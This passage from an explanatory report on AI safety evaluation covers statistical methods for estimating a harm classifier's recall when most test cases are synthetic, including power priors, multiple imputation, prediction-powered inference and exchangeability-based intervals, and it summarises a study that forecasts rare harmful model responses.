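A power prior makes the discount explicit. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000 for including old data in a new Bayesian analysis, as when a clinical trial uses results from an earlier trial. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes how it raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. With synthetic cases as the outside data,

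posterior ∝ likelihood of real data × (likelihood of synthetic data)^a₀ × initial prior.

A power of 0 ignores the outside data, and a power of 1 pools them at full weight. For recall, this means multiplying the synthetic counts by a₀. With a₀ = 0.02, the 920 synthetic cases that the classifier caught count as 18.4 and the 80 that it missed count as 1.6. Leaving aside the initial prior, recall is

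(12 + 18.4) / (20 + 20) = 76%,

with an interval of about 62% to 88%.

| The 1,000 synthetic cases count as | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| 0 cases | 60% |
| 10 cases | 71% |
| 20 cases | 76% |
| 93 cases | 86% |
| 1,000 cases | 91% |

Counting the synthetic cases as 93 corrects for their shared seeds but not for bias, so 93 is a sensible maximum. Counting them as 20 gives the real and synthetic data equal weight, which is the best choice if the bias is about 11 points. This result happens to match the 76% from the 11 other categories, but the two estimates do not confirm each other because they share 20 real cases and depend on arbitrary choices.

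The advantage of a power prior is that a reader can see the discount and try another, but choosing the discount is still difficult. *ANPP* (2024), a paper on combining several earlier clinical trials, cites work that ties the discount parameter a₀ to the variance between groups in a hierarchical model, which again depends on how different the sources are. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a best value by balancing the error from borrowing data that differ against the gain in precision. Its formula gives full weight only to fully compatible data, so a developer would still need to know how compatible the data are.

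Another option is to treat a₀ as unknown and estimate it from the data. In the invented example, the data would support a heavy discount. With a uniform initial prior, catching exactly 12 of 20 real cases is about five times as probable when the synthetic cases are ignored as when they count as 20 cases.

However, learning the discount can lead to too much discounting in large samples. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that as the data grow, the learned power goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, but does not converge to one if they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also concludes that complete pooling is impossible. For safety data, discounting too much is better than discounting too little, though it wastes information when the synthetic cases are nearly right.

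*From priors to performance* also covers a method that mixes an informative prior with a vague one and updates their weights based on the data. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to a uniform prior and to a beta distribution that matches the other categories' 85% average and 8-point spread. If the classifier catches 12 of 20 cases, the weight on the informative prior falls from 50% to about 30%, and the estimate is about 63%. If it catches 17, that weight rises. This method pulls an unusual category's estimate toward the other categories' average less than fixed shrinkage does, but with only 20 cases the weights still depend heavily on the initial choices.

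### Extrapolating within one category

A developer can also extrapolate from data in the same category instead of borrowing from other categories. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict harmful responses too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the harmful behavior. A request that the model refuses almost every time can still have a probability of one in 10,000, so a test with no failures contains more information about risk than the failure count alone.

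The forecast depends on a power law. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n requests, then for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ c × n^(−d),

where c and d are constants. The researchers justify this form with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, and fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the worst request is expected to have a probability of one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The negative logarithm has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 4.1 for 100,000 requests, or a probability of about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the second figure were three in 10,000, the result would be about 6%.

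To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

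These forecasts of a model's rare failures are useful, but they don't measure recall, and a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't. This assumption is hard to meet in a sparse category. With only 20 real requests, the ten highest scores are half the sample rather than its extreme tail, so the developer would have to generate more requests. The ten highest scores among 1,000 synthetic requests might then all come from one or two seeds, and the forecast would apply to the generator's requests, which may not include those that real users will send.

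## Reporting uncertainty when part of the data is synthetic

If the classifier in the invented example catches 920 of 1,000 synthetic cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. This covers only how much the score would vary if the same generator produced another 1,000 cases. A different generator might have produced a very different score, and a single filled-in dataset can't show how different. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, warn that analysts who treat synthetic data as real observations often underestimate their uncertainty for this reason.

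### Filling in the data several times

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with missing answers. Their standard solution is multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in 1987. The analyst fills in the missing data m times with different random draws from a model, analyzes each completed dataset separately, and averages the m estimates. The variance of that average is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B,

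where W is the average of the variances that the usual formula gives for each dataset, and B is the variance of the m estimates around their mean. *Why and when multiple imputation works* divides the total into three parts. W is the ordinary sampling error, B is the extra uncertainty from the missing data, and B/m is there because the analyst made only m draws.

Suppose the developer has five generators write 1,000 cases each, and the classifier's recall on them is 92%, 88%, 95%, 84% and 91%. The average is 90%. In squared percentage points,

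W = 0.9

B = (2² + 2² + 5² + 6² + 1²) / 4 = 17.5

T = 0.9 + 1.2 × 17.5 = 21.9.

The standard error is √21.9, or 4.7 points, about five times the value from any one dataset. About 96% of the total variance comes from differences between generators. According to *Why and when multiple imputation works*, when that share exceeds half, the imputation model affects the result more than the analysis does.

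Five estimates give only a rough idea of B, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of about 2.7 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 77% to 100%, which still excludes the 60% that the classifier scored on real cases, because B measures only how much the generators differ from one another. If all five generators make their cases too explicit and so overstate recall by 30 points, B is the same as if none of them did.

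Intervals can be badly wrong when all the synthetic copies share the same error. In *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, Reiter (2003) repeatedly drew 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and made five synthetic copies of each sample by replacing every value above 10 with an imputed one. When the replacements came from the other values above 10, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.5% of the time. When they came from all 100 values, the estimates were too low by about 2.4 on average, and intervals computed with Rubin's rule contained the true mean only 29% of the time. A generator that replaces unusual abuse with typical abuse introduces much the same error.

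### Why generators are not proper imputations

Rubin's rule is valid only if the imputations are proper. This means that the filled-in data must, on average, give the same estimate and sampling variance as the complete data would have. The between-imputation variance, B, must also be large enough to reflect how much the missing data could have changed the estimate.

Language models can fail all three. Refusals and overly explicit writing bias the estimate. The sampling variance is too small because cases from the same seed are correlated and because a recall of 92% has a smaller variance per case (0.074) than a recall of 60% (0.24).

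The third condition is the hardest to meet. In a proper method, the imputer first draws the model's parameters from the range that the real data allow, and then draws the missing values. The fewer the real cases, the wider that range and the more the draws disagree. The disagreement between five commercial language models depends instead on which models the developer chose and how much their training overlapped, not on the number of real cases. The developer could capture some of the missing uncertainty by resampling the 20 seeds with replacement before each run. B would then include the chance variation in which real cases were collected, but not the tendencies that all the generators share.

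The rule can also fail when the imputer, who fills in the missing data, and the analyst make different assumptions. Xiao-Li Meng addressed this in 1994 with a condition called congeniality. *Reference based multiple imputation* (2021) explains that the imputation and the analysis are congenial if a single Bayesian model can contain both. The imputer's draws then come from that model's predictions of the missing data, and the analyst's estimate and variance match those the model would give for the completed data.

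Suppose the developer generates self-harm messages and assigns the writers' ages at random, and an analyst later uses the data to compare recall for teenagers and adults. The imputation assumes that age makes no difference, so the synthetic cases dilute any real difference the analyst is trying to measure. If the true difference is 20 percentage points and 98% of the cases are synthetic, the filled-in data will show a difference of about 0.4 points.

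The two sets of assumptions can conflict even when the same person fills in the data and analyzes it. In clinical trials, some analysts fill in the treatment group's missing outcomes by assuming that those patients did as well as the control group, then compare the groups with a standard method that doesn't share this assumption. *Multiple Imputation* (2018), a review, quotes the view that such a conflict, called uncongeniality, is "the rule not the exception" unless the analyst is also the imputer. The resulting intervals can be too wide or too narrow, as in simulations that *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* (2019) describes. When a language model generates the data, it is difficult even to check for a conflict, because nobody can write down what the model assumes about self-harm messages.

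### A different rule for fully synthetic data

Rubin's formula is meant for datasets in which most values are real and some are missing. Statistical agencies sometimes release datasets with no real records at all, to protect privacy, and these need a different rule. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003) gave one in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*:

T = (1 + 1/m)B − W.

The minus sign prevents double counting. Each fully synthetic dataset is a new random sample, so its estimate varies both because the real data leave the model's parameters uncertain and because the new sample adds its own sampling error. As *G-formula for causal inference via multiple imputation* (2023) points out, B already contains both sources of variation. If V is the variance of the estimate from the real data, then B is about V + W. The average of m synthetic estimates has variance V + B/m,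 and replacing V with B − W gives the formula.

Reiter derived a third rule for partially synthetic data, in which an agency replaces selected real values, such as very high incomes, and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows all three rules applied to the five generators.

| Type of data | Variance rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data with missing values filled in | W + (1 + 1/m)B | 4.7 points |
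| Real data with chosen values replaced | W + B/m | 2.1 points |
| Fully synthetic | (1 + 1/m)B − W | 4.5 points |

The developer's five test sets are fully synthetic, so the last rule fits most closely. The first rule gives nearly the same answer here because W is tiny. But with only 93 cases per set and the same scores, the standard error would be 5.5 points under the first rule and 3.4 under the last.

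The fully synthetic rule can also produce a negative variance, particularly when there are few datasets, as *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) notes. If the five scores had been 90%, 90%, 91%, 90% and 89%, T would be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. In Reiter's simulations of partially synthetic data, the fully synthetic rule gave a negative variance in all 5,000 runs. None of the three rules corrects a shared bias, because they all assume the imputation model is right.

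### Correcting predictions with real labels

Correcting a bias requires real data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this when real inputs are plentiful but human labels are not. A model predicts a label for every input, people label a random sample, and the analyst uses that sample to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction on the unlabeled inputs + average of (human label − prediction) on the labeled inputs.

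Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot responds harmfully to real requests. People grade 500 responses and find 12% harmful, while a judge model labels 9% of the same responses harmful. The judge labels 8% harmful in another 10,000 responses that people haven't graded. The estimated rate of harmful responses is then 8% + (12% − 9%), or 11%.

If the judge and the human graders disagree on 5% of responses, the standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 from the 500 human grades alone. Getting the same precision from human grades alone would take about 1,000 of them. The estimate is more precise because the human and judge grades for a response usually match, so the difference between them varies less than the grades themselves. Consistent errors by the judge don't bias the estimate.

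Abdel-Azim and colleagues explain that the method requires the inputs that get labels to be chosen at random. They also warn that poor predictions can make it less precise than using the labeled data alone.

A sparse category is usually short of real inputs, not just labels. The developer in the invented example might try to apply the same correction to the synthetic cases by measuring the real–synthetic gap and adding it to the synthetic recall:

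92% + (60% − 92%) = 60%.

This returns the real recall whatever the synthetic recall was, because the synthetic recall is added once and subtracted once. The standard error is still 11 points. Using one set of synthetic cases for the score and another for the gap would be slightly worse, since their sampling errors would no longer cancel. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because its 10,000 additional inputs are real and its labels are paired with predictions.

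### Synthetic cases paired with real ones

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, create such pairs for fully synthetic text. They start with a small set of real texts labeled by humans and a large set of unlabeled real texts. For each real text, labeled or not, they ask a language model to write one new text based on it and then label the new text.

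Their estimator uses the generalized method of moments, which combines several sources of information and weights them according to how their errors are correlated. For a simple average it amounts to

estimate = r − β(s_labeled − s_all),

where r is the average on the labeled real texts, s_labeled is the average on their synthetic partners, and s_all is the average on the partners of all the real texts. The number β is the slope from a regression of the real labels on their partners' labels. If the partners of the labeled texts score higher than partners in general, the labeled texts probably score higher than usual too, so the formula lowers the estimate. A bias that affects all the synthetic texts drops out of the subtraction.

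If ρ is the correlation between a real text's label and its partner's label, and the unlabeled texts far outnumber the labeled ones, the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of human labels would. A correlation of zero doesn't reduce the variance, but doesn't increase it in large samples.

Byun and colleagues tested this on regressions with real text, such as one estimating how hedging affects the perceived politeness of online requests. In all eight tasks, their estimator had a lower average squared error than the alternatives, by more than 50% when few texts had labels. The intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. Adding synthetic texts also worked better than using the language model only to predict labels for real ones.

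This is strong evidence that imperfect synthetic text can make an estimate more precise, but the method can't help the invented developer, who has no unlabeled real texts. All 20 real cases have labels, so s_labeled and s_all are equal and the correction is zero. Writing 50 variations of each seed instead of one doesn't change that. The extra information in the experiments came from unlabeled real texts, and the synthetic texts helped to extract it. Even a developer who found such real texts would have to estimate β from 20 pairs, and Byun and colleagues caution that their guarantees may fail when labeled data are extremely scarce.

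### Falling back on real data

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents GESPI, a method that limits the damage bad synthetic data can do. GESPI runs the same statistical procedure three times: on the real data at the chosen error rate α, on the real data at a slightly higher rate α + ε, and on the pooled real and synthetic data at α. When the procedure produces an interval, GESPI keeps the values that are in the first interval and in at least one of the other two.

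With α and ε both at 5%, the 20 real cases give a 95% interval of 39% to 78% and a 90% interval of 42% to 76%. The pooled interval, 90% to 93%, doesn't overlap with either, so GESPI discards it and returns 42% to 76%. The bad synthetic data did little harm, but the returned interval is narrower than the real cases' 95% interval only because the guarantee has dropped from 95% to 90%.

Perfect synthetic data would have given the same interval. Bashari and colleagues prove that the result always lies between the two real-data results, so in this example the width can fall only from 39 points to 34. Good synthetic data do improve the actual error rate, which would be close to 5% instead of 10%. GESPI is therefore a safe way to use synthetic data of unknown quality, but it can't produce a precise estimate from 20 real cases.

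One of their experiments also shows why a developer shouldn't judge synthetic data by eye. They used generated photographs to calibrate an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one 95% of the time. The generated Siberian huskies looked realistic, but calibrating with those images alone produced sets that contained the right label only about 60% of the time.

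### Learning the gap from other categories

The 11 other harm categories have ample real data, so the developer can generate synthetic cases for them too and measure how far the synthetic scores are from the real ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows when gaps measured on other tasks justify an interval for a task with no real data.

A task is a quantity to estimate together with the population it describes, such as recall on real fraud messages. The key assumption, task exchangeability, is that the tasks and their real datasets could be put in any order without changing their joint probability distribution. Before seeing the results, the developer must have no reason to expect the new task's gap to rank higher or lower than the others. The assumption allows the gaps to be large and all in the same direction.

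The main algorithm has five steps:

1. Generate synthetic data for the new task and for each of the T earlier tasks in the same way.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the new task's synthetic score, with error rate α₁.
3. For each earlier task, calculate a confidence interval for the gap (real minus synthetic), with error rate α₂.
4. Take a low value from the lower ends of these gap intervals and a high value from the upper ends, so that the new task's gap interval would fall outside that range with probability at most α₃.
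5. Add the low value to the bottom of the synthetic interval and the high value to the top.

The fourth step works because exchangeability makes the new task equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 tasks. The final interval can miss the true value only if the synthetic interval fails, the new task's own gap interval would have failed, or that task's rank is extreme. The chance of a miss is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃, even if the synthetic data are inaccurate.

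Tan and Zrnic tested the algorithm on the American National Election Studies, in which people rate groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Other researchers had already asked GPT-3.5 to answer as each respondent would. Each of the 33 tasks paired one of eleven rated groups with one of three kinds of respondent (Democrats, Republicans or independents). Tan and Zrnic measured the gaps between real and simulated ratings in the 2016 survey, and aimed to estimate the average ratings in 2020 from the simulated answers alone.

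Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained the 2020 survey average in one of the 33 tasks (3%). The new intervals contained it in 97% of tasks, above the 85% target, but they were wide, with a median width of 29.8 points on the 100-point scale.

The method also did well in a test closer to AI evaluation, where it used votes from an automated rater to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. Intervals that treated those votes as human contained the human result for 19% of the 73 chatbots. The method's intervals contained it for all 73, with a median width of 6.7 points.

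Much of the intervals' width comes from adding three separate error allowances. In simulations with 40 earlier tasks and gaps with a standard deviation of 10 points, intervals meant to have 90% coverage had 99% coverage and averaged 51 points wide.

### An interval for the sparse category

With 11 other categories, the main algorithm needs α₃ to be at least 2/12, or 17%, because it has to allow for an extreme rank at either end. Tan and Zrnic's version for estimating several quantities at once reduces each category to one number, the largest gap in either direction that is consistent with its data. The sparse category then has a 1 in 12 chance of having the largest number, so α₃ can be 8.3%.

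Suppose the largest number among the other 11 is 30 points. With α₁ at 1%, the interval for synthetic recall is about 90% to 94%. Widening it by 30 points each way and capping it at 100% gives 60% to 100%. If α₂ is 4%, the widened interval's coverage is at least 100% − 1% − 4% − 8.3%, or about 87%.

This calculation treats the 1,000 synthetic cases as independent once the seeds are fixed. That is justified only if the developer also used 20 seeds for each of the other categories, so that their gaps also include variation from the choice of seeds. Otherwise the synthetic interval should reflect an effective sample size of about 93, which lowers the lower limit to about 52%.

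The result still reflects the uncertainty much better than 90% to 94% does. The developer could also have calculated it without any real cases in the sparse category. Tan and Zrnic suggest combining such an interval with one from any available real data by keeping only the overlap. Here, the overlap of 60% to 100% and 39% to 78% is 60% to 78%. The error rates of the two intervals add up, so the coverage is at least about 82%. Adding them doesn't require the intervals to be independent, so this holds even though the 20 real cases were also the seeds.

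More categories with ample real data would allow a stronger guarantee. The developer would need 24 such categories to reach 95% with one percentage point set aside for the other errors.

### Whether harm categories are exchangeable

The developer singled out the twelfth category because it has few real cases, which is a reason to doubt exchangeability. The scarcity may widen the gap, because the generator may have learned less about a rare harm and the classifier was trained on fewer real examples of it.

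Unequal sample sizes are a separate, more manageable problem. The main theorem requires both the tasks and the datasets to be exchangeable, but a dataset of 20 cases is not exchangeable with one of 500. Tan and Zrnic give a more cautious version that assumes only that the tasks are exchangeable and divides α₂ among the earlier tasks. If the other categories have 500 real cases each, using this version would lower the bottom of the interval by about two points, to 58%.

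The measured gap in the sparse category is 32 points, which is more than the 30 that the others allow. Under exchangeability, the sparse category would have the largest gap one time in 12, so this alone is weak evidence against the assumption. The gap is also a noisy measurement from 20 cases. The developer can do more informative checks:

- Compare the gaps with the number of real cases across the 11 other categories. A gap that grows as the count falls is a warning, but with 11 points the correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The sparse category also lies outside the range of the others, so any trend has to be extrapolated.
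- Make a large category artificially sparse. The developer hides all but 20 of its real cases, generates 1,000 from those, retrains the classifier without the hidden cases, and measures the gap on them. Repeating this for all 11 categories gives much more comparable gaps. It does not reproduce a generator's ignorance of a rare harm, since the generator has still seen plenty of fraud.
- Use categories that were once sparse and later gained real cases. These are the best comparison because the same process selected them, but a developer may have only a few.

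If some categories seem more relevant than others, the developer can give them more weight. Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage then falls short of the original guarantee by at most a penalty that depends on how far the weighted categories are from being exchangeable with the new one. The penalty helps explain the risk, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing the sparse category's gap. Weighting can also lower the guarantee. If only five of the 11 categories count, the sparse one has a 1 in 6 chance of having the largest gap, so the guarantee can't exceed 83% even before accounting for the other errors.

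Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over categories drawn from the same population, so, as with shrinkage, coverage for an unusual category can be much lower than the stated level. An interval based on the 11 categories as they stand is therefore best read as showing the minimum uncertainty. If the artificial-scarcity test showed that gaps are typically 10 points larger with only 20 seeds, an interval of 50% to 100% would be more defensible than 60% to 100%.

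### What to report

Readers can judge a result for a sparse category only if they can tell the real evidence from the synthetic. For the invented example, a report could include the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Real cases | 20, with how the developer found them |
| Recall on real cases | 12 of 20, or 60% (95% Wilson interval 39% to 78%) |
| Synthetic cases | 1,000, from 20 seeds that are also the real test cases |
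| Recall on synthetic cases | 920 of 1,000, or 92% |
| Generator | Model and version, prompt, and number of refusals |
| Judge | Model and version, what it filtered or labeled, and how many kept and rejected cases people checked |
| Interval method | Name, stated coverage, and main assumption |

The developer should report the two recall figures separately, because pooling them hides the gap between them. If it also publishes an average over all 12 categories, it should state which of the two figures the average includes.

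Readers can check for self-bias if they know which models served as the generator and the judge. The number of refusals and the check of rejected cases give them some idea of what is missing from the test.

The interval method matters as much as the score. The same classifier's recall interval is 90% to 94% if the synthetic cases count as real, 77% to 100% with five generators and Rubin's rule, 60% to 100% with gaps from the other categories, and 39% to 78% from the real cases alone. Because the intervals differ so much, the developer should choose the method before seeing the results and say so in the report.
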